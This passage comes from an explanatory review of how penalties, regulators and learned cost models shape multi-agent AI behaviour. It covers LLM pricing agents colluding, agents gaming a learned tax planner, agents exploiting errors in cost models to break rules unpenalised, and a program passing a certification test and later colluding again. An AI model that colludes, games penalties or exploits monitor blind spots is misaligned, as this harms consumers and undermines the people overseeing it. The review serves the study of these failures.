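Garra compared three remedies in the DeepSeek-V3.1 market, with seven runs for each prompt. In the first, the prompt warned agents that someone was monitoring the market. In the second, a simulated regulator charged damages for high prices. In the third, a new seller entered and set random prices centred on the old competitive price. The index in the table is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

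| Remedy | Index, profitability prompt | Runs above the competitive price, profitability prompt | Index, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 |
| Damages | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 |
| New seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 |

The warning lowered prices where they had been high, but most of those runs stayed above the competitive level. The new seller had the largest effect, partly through ordinary competition, since a third seller takes customers from the other two. Garra allowed for this by measuring the index against a lower competitive price of 1.38. Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from so few runs and only one model.

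The damages have the same form as the penalties in earlier sections. In each period, a seller's profit becomes

profit − φ × X

where X is the overcharge that the seller has accumulated and φ is a probability of detection that rises with the average price in the market. Garra based this on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine has no effect on the price that a cartel eventually settles on, whereas damages that grow with the overcharge bring it down. The agents were never told about the regulator and saw only their reduced profits. Garra searched their notes and found no clear sign that they had noticed it.

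The two-seller game shows why a charge on high prices works where a fine for agreement cannot. Suppose any seller that charges more than the competitive price pays f a day, including one that slightly undercuts a high-priced rival. Undercutting still gains 0.5 today, but the high price is now worth only 0.5 − f more than competing on each later day. The condition for high prices to last becomes

δ ≥ 0.5 / (1 − f)

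With f = 0.3, the sellers need a δ of at least 0.71 instead of 0.5. If f is 0.5 or higher, no amount of patience is enough. The charge applies whether the sellers made an agreement, learned to punish each other or misjudged the market.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that sanctions reduced collusion more than verbal instructions did. Their system checks public market data for signs of coordination and applies penalties from a published list, which also explains how sellers can regain good standing. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, and average severity fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on their scale. They measured collusion by how far each seller specialised and how concentrated the market became. If the penalties were based on the same signs, the agents may partly have learned to avoid those signs, so a separate measure of what customers paid would make the result more convincing.

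Both kinds of sanction depend on good measurements. Garra's simulated regulator knew the competitive and monopoly prices exactly, much as the designer of the cleaning gridworld knew every way to cheat. In a real market, nobody knows the demand formula, and prices may be high because costs are high. A regulator that sets the competitive price too low will punish honest sellers, and setting it too high will let some overcharging go unpunished.

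Leniency programmes reward the first cartel member to confess, so regulators don't need to estimate a competitive price. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. However, sellers have nothing to confess if their agents never made an agreement.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes testing agents in simulated markets before firms may use them, and reports early evidence that training can steer DeepSeek-R1 towards competitive prices. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's algorithm and test it, which they could not do with a human manager. The choice of rival in such a test would matter a great deal, because Calvano and colleagues' agents at first lost most of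 their extra profit against unfamiliar sellers. A program could therefore pass a short test against an unfamiliar seller and later learn to collude again.

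## Taxes set by formula and taxes set by a learning planner

If a regulator tests a pricing program only once, the program may keep learning while the rule stays fixed. One response is to let the rule learn too. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated government, or planner, to set income taxes for agents that were learning at the same time. They extended the work in a second paper with the same main title (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022).

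An income tax penalizes earning, but it has a different purpose from the penalties in earlier sections. The planner wants agents to keep earning and share some of the proceeds, so an agent exploits the tax by earning as much as before and paying less.

### The simulated economy

Agents move around a grid and gather wood and stone. Building a house takes one unit of each and pays 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Agents can also buy and sell materials among themselves. The main experiments use four or ten agents with fixed skills. Without being programmed to, the most skilled agents learned to buy materials and build, while the least skilled learned to gather and sell.

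An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The rates are marginal, so each applies only to income within its bracket. At the end of the year, each agent pays tax on the coins it gained that year, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among all agents. The planner's inputs include agents' possessions and the prices of materials, but not agents' skill levels.

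Each agent tries to maximise its utility:

utility = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the number of coins the agent has, L is the total labour it has done, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) give η as 0.23 in a preprint of the later paper.

The planner's usual objective is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one agent has everything:

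equality = 1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini

N is the number of agents, and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Suppose four agents have 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins. Their Gini index is 0.45, so equality is 0.4 and the planner scores 0.4 × 100 = 40. If a tax leaves them with 15, 15, 15 and 45 because the richest agent works less, equality rises to 0.67 and the score to 60, even though total output falls from 100 coins to 90.

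### Four ways to set the rates

Zheng and colleagues compared the learning planner with three alternatives, including no tax and a fixed schedule based on 2018 US federal income tax, with rates rising from 10% in the lowest bracket to 37% in the highest.

The third used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best marginal rate at each income z:

rate(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e)

G is the average weight the government gives to the welfare of people earning more than z, where the average over everyone is 1. If the government cares little about extra coins for the rich, G is small and the rate is high. α is the ratio of the income earned around z, which a higher rate discourages, to the number of people above z, who pay the higher rate but are not discouraged by it. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly people's incomes respond to tax.

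The tax rate depends heavily on the elasticity e, which is hard to measure. With illustrative values of G = 0.4 and α = 1.5, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 31%, while an elasticity of 3 gives 12%. In Zheng and colleagues' four-agent economy, a standard statistical estimate put e at 0.87, but the formula produced the best outcomes when they set e to about 3. Their later paper used the higher value, so the formula benefited from tuning that a real government could not easily do.

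The learning planner is a neural network rewarded for the change in its objective. Training it is difficult because changing the tax rates changes the agents' best behaviour, which in turn changes the best tax rates. Zheng and colleagues first trained the agents without taxes, then introduced taxes gradually. They kept the planner's choices highly random so that agents learned to respond to many different tax schedules. When the planner started optimising too early, it failed to improve, partly because the agents' poor decisions gave it misleading rewards.

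### How to pay less tax on the same income

Suppose a tax schedule takes 40% of income up to 50 coins and 10% of anything above that. An agent that earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 20 each year, or 40 in total. If it instead earns nothing in the first year and 100 coins in the second, it pays 20 on the first 50 coins and 5 on the rest, for a total of 25, which is 15 coins less tax on the same income.

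With the two rates swapped, an agent with steady earnings pays 5 a year, or 10 in total, while one that alternates pays 5 + 20 = 25. The loophole therefore comes from a marginal rate that falls as income rises. Moving income from a lean year to a good year saves tax if the moved coins are taxed at a lower rate in the good year than they would have been in the lean year. If rates rise with each bracket and stay the same from year to year, alternating can never save tax.

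In a four-agent economy, an agent that saves 15 coins in tax loses a quarter of that amount from its own share of the revenue. Its net gain is 11.25 coins, and the other three agents lose 3.75 each.

Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming rather than tax evasion, because agents cannot hide income from the planner. But an agent that earns 100 coins over two years can change how much tax it owes by shifting income between the years, so a tax meant to depend on how much agents earn also depends on when they earn it.

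High-earning agents learned to do this under two of the four arrangements:

| Schedule | Where the rates come from | Marginal rates as income rises | Tax gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | Fixed at zero | None | Nothing to avoid |
| US-style | Fixed by law | Rise | Not observed |
| Saez | Formula | Mostly fall | Observed |
| AI Economist | Learned | Rise and fall | Observed |

In the later paper's four-agent economy, the learned schedule had its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and some of its lowest between 160 and 510. Suppose those rates were 50% and 10%. An agent earning 160 coins a year could instead earn 60 in one year and 260 in the next. It would pay 50 coins less tax in the first year and 10 more in the second.

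The distribution of incomes fits this pattern. Under the learned schedule, at least 64% more yearly incomes fell between 204 and 510 coins than under the alternatives, and 92% fewer fell in the top bracket. Gaming may not be the only reason, since the schedule also changed how much agents traded and built.

Zheng and colleagues measured tax avoidance by comparing each agent's tax bill with what it would have owed if it had earned its average income every year. They plot the savings but don't give a total, so it is clearer that agents saved tax than how much they saved.

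The simulation makes this kind of gaming unusually easy. In the utility formula, L adds up labour, so a year of hard work followed by a year of rest counts as no more effort than two ordinary years. Agents also have no rent to pay in a lean year. They discount later rewards, which gives them some reason not to postpone income, but a real household would usually find it harder to go a year without earning.

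Agents can also exploit a learned planner in a way that they can't exploit a fixed schedule. If rates change from year to year, agents can gain by earning more in the years when rates are low, even if everyone pays the same flat rate within a given year. In an interview published by Salesforce, the software company where the project began, one of the researchers said agents found loopholes every time the planner changed its policy.

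### Gamed, but still ahead

In the 2022 experiments, the learned planner lost more revenue as gaming increased. It still collected the most revenue overall and did best on the welfare measures it was trained to improve.

In the 2020 experiments, equality times productivity was 16% higher under the planner than under the Saez formula. Compared with no tax, the planner raised equality by 47% and reduced productivity by 11%, so the product was about 31% higher. In the later paper, the planner outscored the Saez formula by 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. The tuned elasticity probably accounts for some of the drop from 16%, though Zheng and colleagues also changed other details of the simulation.

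Zheng and colleagues attribute this lead mainly to trade, so it is not evidence that the planner found a way to prevent gaming. Under the Saez formula in the 2020 experiments, the most skilled builder gathered more of its own materials and bought fewer from the others. That left it less time to build and reduced the gatherers' incomes. In the later experiments, the two least skilled agents earned too little to owe a higher tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, but the tax still reduced their incomes because their best customer bought less. The Saez formula ignores such effects because it assumes one person's response to a tax does not change what anyone else earns.

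A simpler test by Zheng and colleagues supports this explanation. They built an economy of 100 agents who each decide once how much to work and never trade. The formula's assumptions hold in this economy, and the learned planner produced nearly the same tax schedule and level of welfare as the formula.

The US-style schedule shows that a tax can resist gaming without producing the highest welfare. It was the only tax that agents did not game, which a person could have predicted by checking that its rates always rise with income. The learned planner still produced higher welfare in every setting but one, where the difference in equality times productivity was not statistically significant. A planner trained only to maximize welfare will allow gaming if preventing it would reduce welfare more than the lost revenue does.

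A designer could close the main loophole by taxing each agent's average income over several years. In the first example above, both agents averaged 50 coins a year, so both would pay 40 over two years. The learning planner could not find this solution because Zheng and colleagues let it choose only the tax rates, while they fixed the brackets and collected taxes yearly.

### What the planner optimises and whom it learns from

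The planner learns from a measure of welfare, whereas an automatically adjusted penalty weight responds only to the recorded cost. When gaming reduces welfare, training therefore pushes the planner to change the tax rates. This works because the simulator tracks exactly how many coins each agent has. A real government would have to estimate welfare from imperfect data, and its planner could then exploit errors in the estimate.

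Even with perfect data, someone has to choose the measure used to judge a tax schedule. Equality times productivity leaves out labour, so a schedule could score well by making agents work harder than is good for them. The Saez formula instead maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with more weight on low earners. When Zheng and colleagues trained the planner on a similar weighted sum, its lead over the formula was smaller, at 8% with four agents and 2% with ten.

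The strongest alternative also depends on the measure. The Saez formula always beat the US-style schedule on weighted utility, but often lost to that schedule on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. A large lead over the Saez formula on that measure therefore may not be a large lead over the best simple alternative.

The planner was also evaluated on the same agents it learned from. The agents and the planner trained together for a billion steps, or about ten million simulated tax years, and the results in the 2021 preprint are averages over the last episodes of that training. They show that the planner can cope with strategies it has had time to adapt to, but not how much welfare would fall if agents discovered a new one, or how long the planner would take to recover. All the agents in an economy shared one neural network, so the planner did not face agents that had learned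 independently.

Zheng and colleagues argue that having the planner and the agents learn together avoids the Lucas critique, an objection by the economist Robert Lucas that past data can't show how people will respond to a new policy. Their simulation includes the agents' responses, but only those the simulator allows. Agents can't move abroad, set up a company or hide income.

Repeated runs in the same economy produced similar tax schedules, while different economies produced quite different ones. Zheng and colleagues regard this as a sign that the method adapts well, and they say the simulations are too complex to explain the schedules intuitively. But this sensitivity to the economy also means that a schedule learned in a simulation may suit a real economy badly if the simulation is wrong about who can do what. Zheng and colleagues say their results aren't ready for real-world use.

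### Tests with people

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested one learned schedule on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Groups of four played a simplified version of the game for five minutes at a time, under each of the four tax systems in random order. Players earned a bonus based on their utility. They couldn't trade, because the researchers hadn't found an interface easy enough to use. People also produced less than the trained agents, so the researchers divided the brackets' income limits by three.

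In the first batch (58 people, 51 usable episodes), the learned schedule scored about as well as the Saez and US-style schedules on equality times productivity, and only its lead over no tax was statistically significant. In the second batch (51 people, 60 usable episodes), it did significantly better than all three alternatives on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer players. Because the two findings use different measures, neither confirms the other.

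These tests show that a learned schedule can work reasonably well for people it was not trained on. The rates were fixed in advance, so the tests did not cover a planner that adapts to people. They also provide little evidence about tax gaming, since Zheng and colleagues evaluated welfare and not the timing of income. The screen showed players how many more houses they could profitably build in the current tax year, which may have discouraged them from planning across years.

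Unlike the trained agents, some people also blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trade was partly responsible, since a player who can't trade with others has less to lose by shutting them out.

### Larger economies and remaining doubts

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking of the tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare, and because the simulation leaves out responses its agents cannot make.

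Rawat also describes TaxAI, a later and larger simulated economy that Mi and colleagues introduced in 2024 and calibrated to US data. In it, up to ten thousand households decide how much to work, spend and save. Several learning methods did better than two classical ones, and the households again learned to avoid tax. This second result suggests that tax avoidance is not limited to the house-building game, although TaxAI does not directly replicate the comparison between the Saez formula and the AI Economist.

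In 2025, Mi and colleagues reported that output per person in TaxAI under a newer learned planner was four times that under the Saez formula and nineteen times that under the 2022 US federal schedule. Changing tax rates seems very unlikely to have effects this large in a real economy, so the planner may have found something that works only in the simulator, much as the hide-and-seek agents exploited their simulator's physics.

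More realistic simulated agents would help, and one way to build them is to fit them to records of human behavior. But in a 2025 survey cited by Rawat, Tacchetti and colleagues warn that such models are unreliable when people know they are being modelled and act strategically. For example, taxpayers who knew that a planner learned from their incomes could change what they earned this year to influence their later tax rates.

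## Learned costs in cooperative teams

The learning planner in the tax experiments chose the rates without having to estimate anyone's income, because the simulator recorded it exactly. Designers often have no such measurements of the harm they want to prevent, or find it too expensive to collect enough of them for training. They can instead train a model to estimate the cost, and the agents learn to keep the estimate low. SMALL does this for teams of agents by deriving a cost from a rule in ordinary language, while CA-MAMBA learns to predict a cost that the environment already measures. Both methods model the task as a constrained Markov game in which the agents share a reward and face an adjustable penalty weight, so an error in the estimate changes the penalty for a violation.

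### Turning a written rule into a cost

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) designed SMALL for people who can describe a danger but can't write a cost function (*Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*). Writing one takes a lot of knowledge. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* that the designer of a robot's cost function must know every harmful object in advance.

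One of the rules in Wang and colleagues' experiments tells the agents that they have magic shoes for walking on lava and meadow but cannot swim. SMALL turns such a rule into a cost in five steps:

1. A large language model such as GPT-3.5 condenses the rule, for instance to "avoid water".
2. A smaller language model, BERT, converts the condensed rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
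3. A hand-written program describes each agent's surroundings in words, such as "Agent is on a water tile", and BERT embeds the description.
4. Another language model, Llama3-8B, reads the rule and the description and answers yes or no to the question of whether the agent has broken the rule.
5. SMALL multiplies the answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no, by the similarity between the two embeddings.

cost = answer × similarity

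The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, which usually means the texts are unrelated.

Before training the agents, Wang and colleagues adjust BERT with sets of three rules. Two of the rules in each set forbid the same thing in different words, and the third forbids something else. Training minimises

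max(0, α + distance between the matching rules − distance between the unrelated rules)

where α is a margin. Suppose α is 0.5, the matching rules are 0.2 apart and the unrelated ones are 0.4 apart. The result is 0.3, and it falls to zero only when the unrelated rules are at least 0.7 apart. This teaches BERT to recognise paraphrases of a rule. It doesn't teach BERT how similar a rule should be to a description of someone breaking it, although the cost depends on that similarity.

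Lou and colleagues' earlier single-agent system recorded a cost of 1 whenever the similarity passed a threshold, without using a yes-or-no question. But similarity indicates whether two texts concern the same thing, not whether the agent has broken the rule. "Avoid water" may resemble a description of an agent beside the water almost as much as a description of an agent in it. Wang and colleagues added the yes-or-no question because they found that similarity alone was not enough.

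### How errors make a violation cheaper

If an agent steps into water that the rule forbids, a hand-coded cost would be 1. If Llama3-8B outputs "no" and the similarity is 0.8, the learned cost is 0 × 0.8 = 0. If it outputs "yes" and the similarity is 0.3, the learned cost is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3.

Wang and colleagues' settings show how the size of the cost can change an agent's route. They list a penalty weight of 0.78 and a discount factor of 0.95, and in one of their environments each agent looks for a ball worth up to 3 points. Suppose the ball lies just beyond a water tile, and the agent can cross the water or go round. Arriving two steps later reduces the ball's discounted value by about 0.31 points, and six steps later by about 0.84. At a cost of 1, the penalty for crossing is 0.78, so the agent prefers any detour of up to five steps. At a cost of 0.3, the penalty is only 0.23, and even a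 two-step detour isn't worth taking. At a cost of 0, the agent always crosses.

An adjustable weight doesn't correct these errors in SMALL because it responds only to the predicted cost, just as it didn't correct for the bumper that missed half of all contacts. If every violation has a predicted cost of 0.3 instead of 1, the limit allows over three times as many violations as the designer intended.

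Uneven errors are worse, because they give agents a reason to choose the violations with the lowest predicted costs. At a weight of 5, a violation that gains 2 points leaves the agent 2.5 points worse off if its similarity is 0.9, but 0.5 points better off if its similarity is 0.3. If the answer is "no", the agent keeps the full 2 points. Raising the weight to 7 would deter the agent at a similarity of 0.3, but no weight would deter it when the answer is "no".

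The 2024 formula could even have rewarded a violation. Wang and colleagues assumed that the similarity lies between 0 and 1, but a cosine can be as low as −1. A "yes" with a similarity of −0.2 would give a cost of −0.2, and subtracting that negative cost would raise the reward. The version they published in 2026 replaces negative similarities with zero, so such a violation no longer raises the reward, but it still carries no penalty.

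The published version also uses a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, to answer the yes-or-no question. In Tran and Yu's experiments, this model, before training, set prices far above what a monopolist would charge. Reading a short description is easier than setting prices, but a wrong "no" from this model removes the whole penalty.

### The LaMaSafe tests

To test SMALL, Wang and colleagues built a set of environments called LaMaSafe. In the grid version, two agents look for their own balls among tiles of lava, water and grass, and must not bump into each other. In the 3D version, simulated robots move towards targets on a plane while avoiding blue circles and other robots. Wang and colleagues used three kinds of robot and three levels of difficulty, with three training runs per condition.

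The baselines for SMALL were MAPPO and HAPPO, two standard algorithms for training teams. All the agents received the embedding of the rule as an input, but only those trained with SMALL received a penalty for breaking it. Teams trained with SMALL usually earned slightly less reward and had far fewer violations, with very low costs in almost every environment. This shows that a penalty derived from text works much better than no penalty. In some easier layouts with four robots, however, violations also fell over time without SMALL, so a low count doesn't always mean the learned cost is working.

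A more demanding test compared SMALL with versions of the same algorithms trained on the simulator's hand-coded cost. With four robots at the hardest level, most SMALL teams did about as well as the teams trained on the hand-coded cost or slightly worse, and a few did better. Wang and colleagues suggest the better results may come from errors in the learned cost, which may treat some risky but rewarding actions as acceptable. They say this could encourage bold strategies "even if it means breaking the rules".

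Wang and colleagues present the agents' boldness partly as a strength, but it would be specification gaming if the agents gained reward by breaking rules where the learned cost was too low. Checking this would require comparing the predicted cost with the number of real violations during training, which they don't report. If the predicted cost fell while real violations stayed the same or rose, the agents would probably be exploiting the cost model.

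They did remove parts of SMALL one at a time, in an easy layout with two robots:

| Version of SMALL | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11.62 | 5.82 |
| BERT not adjusted | 6.33 | 10.45 |
| Rule not condensed | 12.50 | 10.75 |
| Descriptions not filtered | 7.89 | 9.62 |
| No yes-or-no question | 5.12 | 4.78 |

Without the question, SMALL penalises every situation that resembles the rule, so the robots stay away from hazards and reach fewer targets. Asking the question more than doubled the reward. The average cost also rose by about 1, but the complete version's standard deviation of 4.24 is too large to tell whether the question led to more violations.

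### What the violation counts measure

In 2024, Wang and colleagues wrote that neither training nor evaluation with their method requires the ground-truth cost, which is the simulator's own record of violations. Their method is consistent with the claim about training, but the costs they report come from hand-coded rules in the simulator. On the grid, the simulator adds 1 for each step that an agent spends on a forbidden tile or in the same cell as another agent. In the 3D version, it adds a cost whenever a robot's edge is within a metre of the centre of a blue hazard. Wang and colleagues also coded a rule for collisions between robots, but they describe the reported 3D cost as the number of contacts with hazards. In the published version, they correct the claim, writing that they used ground-truth signals only for evaluation and never gave them to the agents.

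Counting violations with hand-coded rules makes the results more convincing, because any violation that Llama3-8B missed could still be counted. But it also required someone to write the cost function that SMALL is supposed to make unnecessary. The tests therefore cover rules that are easy to code, such as keeping a metre away from a blue circle, and give less information about rules that are hard to code, for which SMALL would be most useful.

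The counts also depend on which rules the agents received. All 83 rules that the 2024 paper lists for the grid permit lava and grass and forbid water. One of the two grid layouts is all lava except for one safe path. If Wang and colleagues used only the listed rules, agents could cross that layout anywhere and could break a rule only by colliding.

SMALL may not be able to detect those collisions. It learns how to interpret the rule, but it can only apply the rule to descriptions of the grid produced by a hand-written program. The program has four kinds of description: the agent is on a safe tile, on a hazardous tile, beside a hazardous tile or beside a ball. None of them mentions another agent. If the program uses only these descriptions, two agents that collide on a safe tile are both described as being on a safe tile, and the predicted cost is likely to be zero.

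Of the 86 rules listed for the 3D version, 36 describe the blue circles indirectly, for example as "the tears of the sky". Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for these rules, so it is unclear whether SMALL interprets them correctly. The published version adds a motorway environment with rules from the UK Highway Code. Wang and colleagues state in its abstract that SMALL gives no formal guarantee of safety.

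### Predicting cost inside a learned simulator

In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) start from a cost that the environment can measure, such as the number of units a team loses in a battle. Their method, CA-MAMBA, learns a world model, which is a simulator built from experience. It does most of its training inside this simulator so that the agents need fewer actual battles to learn.

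The agents first play a complete episode in the real environment, which in these experiments is a video game or a robot simulator. CA-MAMBA stores the episode, records its cost and trains the world model on past episodes to predict what will happen next, the team's reward and each agent's cost. Starting from stored situations, the model then imagines 14 steps ahead, and the agents learn from the imagined results. They try to maximise

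imagined reward − λ × imagined cost

CA-MAMBA rescales both quantities so that they count equally when the penalty weight λ is 1. It updates λ by the usual rule, using the cost measured in the latest real episode. The predicted cost therefore guides only the agents' choice of actions, whereas in SMALL it also determines the weight.

### StarCraft battles and running robots

Shmueli and Shperberg first tested CA-MAMBA on battles from the strategy game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit. The cost is the number of units the team loses. If any enemies remain at the end, the team's survivors count as lost too, which stops a team from meeting a limit of zero casualties by running away. But the survivors don't count as lost if a unit dies on the final step, so a team of eight that hid until then and lost one unit would have a cost of 1 instead of 8. Shmueli and Shperberg don't report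 that any team did this.

The experiments compared CA-MAMBA with Gu and colleagues' two methods for constrained teams, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which have no world model. They used 12 battle maps, each with a limit of zero and a higher limit, for 24 configurations. After 100,000 steps, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both methods in 23 configurations and a higher win rate in 22, but in 22 configurations the other methods had not yet won any battles. With ten times as much experience, MAPPO-Lagrangian was about level with CA-MAMBA, and with fifty times as much it had the lower cost in most configurations. The world model made learning faster, but it didn't reduce the cost below what MAPPO-Lagrangian could eventually reach.

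No method met a limit of zero casualties within 100,000 steps. CA-MAMBA met 5 of the 12 higher limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian met 5 after a million steps and 8 after five million.

To find out why CA-MAMBA missed so many limits, Shmueli and Shperberg varied the penalty weight on a map with eight marines on each side and a limit of zero:

| How they set the weight | Final weight | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
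| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Adjusted by imagined cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| Adjusted by measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

Penalising the world model's predicted cost at a weight of 1 reduced losses by two-thirds, so the predictions were useful. The adjustable weight rose too slowly. CA-MAMBA updates it four times per episode with a step size of 0.00001, so losing all eight marines adds only 4 × 0.00001 × 8 = 0.00032 to the weight. But at a fixed weight of 5, the agents learned to avoid combat. They won no battles and had the highest possible cost, because all their survivors counted as lost.

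A moderate penalty also led to more victories, since a team that keeps its marines alive is more likely to win. Reward and cost mostly encourage the same behavior here, so the agents have less reason to exploit the cost than if they could win by sacrificing units.

Reward and cost conflict more in the robot tests. Two or four agents each control some of the joints of a simulated robot, which earns reward for running and incurs a cost at each step when it exceeds a speed limit. With a cost limit of 25 and a million steps of training, CA-MAMBA earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward as the other two methods. All three met the limit on average, but the other two did so because their robots had barely learned to move.

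CA-MAMBA's teams were sometimes unsafe while learning. On a four-legged robot with two agents, the average cost reached 83 after 800,000 steps, then fell to 17. CA-MAMBA also exceeded all three tighter limits that Shmueli and Shperberg tried with the standard step size. On a two-legged robot with a limit of 5, the average cost was 18. A fixed penalty weight of 1 reduced it to between 0.6 and 2.4 at about the same reward, while removing the penalty raised it to over 400. As in StarCraft, the predictions were good enough for the team to achieve a lower cost than it did with the adjustable weight.

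### Why the weight should follow measured cost

Shmueli and Shperberg compared predicted and measured costs in 18 runs, and the predictions were too low in 17 of them. With the standard adjustable weight, the model underestimated the cost by about a third in both the eight-marine battle and the two-legged robot task, although the error varied a lot between the robot runs.

If the weight responded to predictions that were a third too low, a limit of 5 would allow an actual cost of 7.5, because the weight would stop rising once the predicted cost reached 5. SafeDreamer, an earlier single-agent system, adjusts its weight from predicted costs when it trains inside its model. The table above shows the result of doing this on the eight-marine map, where the weight reached only 0.22 instead of 0.54. The teams lost slightly more marines, though the difference is small given three runs of each kind.

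A weight that follows measured cost isn't affected by this error. With CA-MAMBA's rescaling, the agents also learn the same behavior if every predicted cost is a third too low. The model needs to predict correctly which actions cost more than others. With such a weight, SMALL's similarity of 0.3 would do no harm if it applied equally to every violation, but SMALL is designed to work without the measured cost that the weight requires.

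The model's predictions of future costs are probably too low mainly because of errors in predicting what will happen next, since its estimates of the current step's cost were accurate on average. Agents may also seek out situations whose cost the model underestimates, but that can't fully explain the low predictions. On the eight-marine map, the model also underestimated future costs for teams with a penalty weight of zero, which had no reason to look for such situations.

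Those errors are more likely in teams because CA-MAMBA's model draws each agent's next state independently. Suppose a gust of wind pushes two drones into the same gap half the time and pushes neither the rest of the time. A model can correctly predict that each drone has a 50% chance of entering the gap, but if it treats the two as independent, it predicts a 25% chance that both will enter. It therefore underestimates the expected cost of a collision by half.

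### An unsafe action with a predicted cost of zero

Measured cost can correct a penalty weight that is too low, but it can't correct a prediction of zero. Shmueli and Shperberg prove this with a small counterexample. An agent chooses once between two actions, and the cost limit is zero:

| Action | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

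The model has never learned about the harm, so it predicts no cost for either action. The agent scores the safe action 0 − λ × 0 = 0 and the unsafe one 1 − λ × 0 = 1, so it chooses the unsafe one. The measured cost of 1 exceeds the limit, so the weight λ rises. With a step size of 0.1, it is 1 after 10 rounds and 100 after 1,000. Because the weight multiplies a predicted cost of 0, it rises without end and the agent never changes its choice.

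The weight λ has no effect only when the predicted cost is zero. If the prediction were too low but still positive, say 0.3, the unsafe action would be worth 1 − 0.3λ, and the agent would switch to the safe action once λ passed 3.33. With the correct prediction of 1, it would switch once λ passed 1.

This is a blind spot, like the warehouse robot's side without a bumper. Here, though, the system records the violation, and the designer could at least take the rising weight as a warning. But the weight can also rise because the limit is impossible to meet. In the StarCraft battles with a limit of zero, the weight never fell, even though the model's predictions were useful.

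### How training leads agents into blind spots

A penalty can push an agent into a blind spot, as it pushed the warehouse robot onto the path along the wall, and this can increase the harm. Suppose the agent in the counterexample has a third action with a reward of 1.5 and a cost of 0.2, which the model predicts correctly, and the cost limit is 0.1. At first the agent chooses the third action because it has the highest reward. Its measured cost is above the limit, so the weight rises. Once the weight passes 2.5, the third action is worth less than 1, and the agent switches to the unsafe action. The true cost jumps from 0.2 to 1, so the weight rises faster and the third action becomes even less attractive.

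A team can exploit a learned cost model even when the model is accurate on average. Suppose a team can choose between 100 routes that all have the same reward and a true cost of 1. The model predicts the cost correctly for 99 routes and predicts zero for the other. Its average error is 0.01, but a team that minimises predicted cost will always take the route with an error of 1. In general, agents that search for low predicted costs will find both places where the cost is low and places where the model underestimates it.

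Models are most likely to be wrong about situations that rarely appear in their data. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of training inside learned models, which agents can exploit by visiting regions with little data. CA-MAMBA has some protection because it adds each real episode to the world model's data, so an agent that chose the unsafe action would produce evidence of the harm that the model could learn from. The counterexample assumes that this doesn't happen. SMALL has no such protection, since nothing in its training gives the cost model data about violations it has missed.

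Even with new data, a model may not learn to predict rare harms. If a violation occurs in one step out of 1,000, a model that always predicts zero is right 99.9% of the time. A model that predicts the same small cost for every action can have zero average error and still be useless to an agent. A more informative measure would be the fraction of steps with a unit death that the model predicted, which Shmueli and Shperberg haven't measured. Unit losses fell sharply at a weight of 1, so the model must have predicted some of these deaths, but it may have missed others.

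The teams that avoided combat at a weight of 5 may have exploited an error in the model's cost predictions. Shmueli and Shperberg attribute their behavior to the weight being too high before the model had learned the task. But in runs with that weight, the model's estimate of the cost still to come averaged 0.13, whereas avoiding combat led to a cost of 8 in almost every episode. Discounting explains only part of this gap, because a cost 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its full value. If the model failed to predict the cost of surviving while enemies remained, hiding would have kept the predicted cost near zero even though the measured cost was as high as possible.

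Allowing for the model's uncertainty can protect against blind spots. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) learns a cost model that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and adjusts the planning cost to account for it. If the model in the original counterexample predicted zero cost for the unsafe action but added 0.5 for uncertainty, the agent would switch to the safe action once the weight passed 2. The theory assumes that the uncertainty estimates are reliable. If the model predicted zero cost with no uncertainty, the agent would keep choosing the unsafe action. For systems in which a single violation is unacceptable, Shmueli and Shperberg recommend adding an external filter, called a shield. But a shield also needs a model of what is dangerous, and it can't block an action that its model wrongly classifies as safe.

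## Language-model agents that check each other's work

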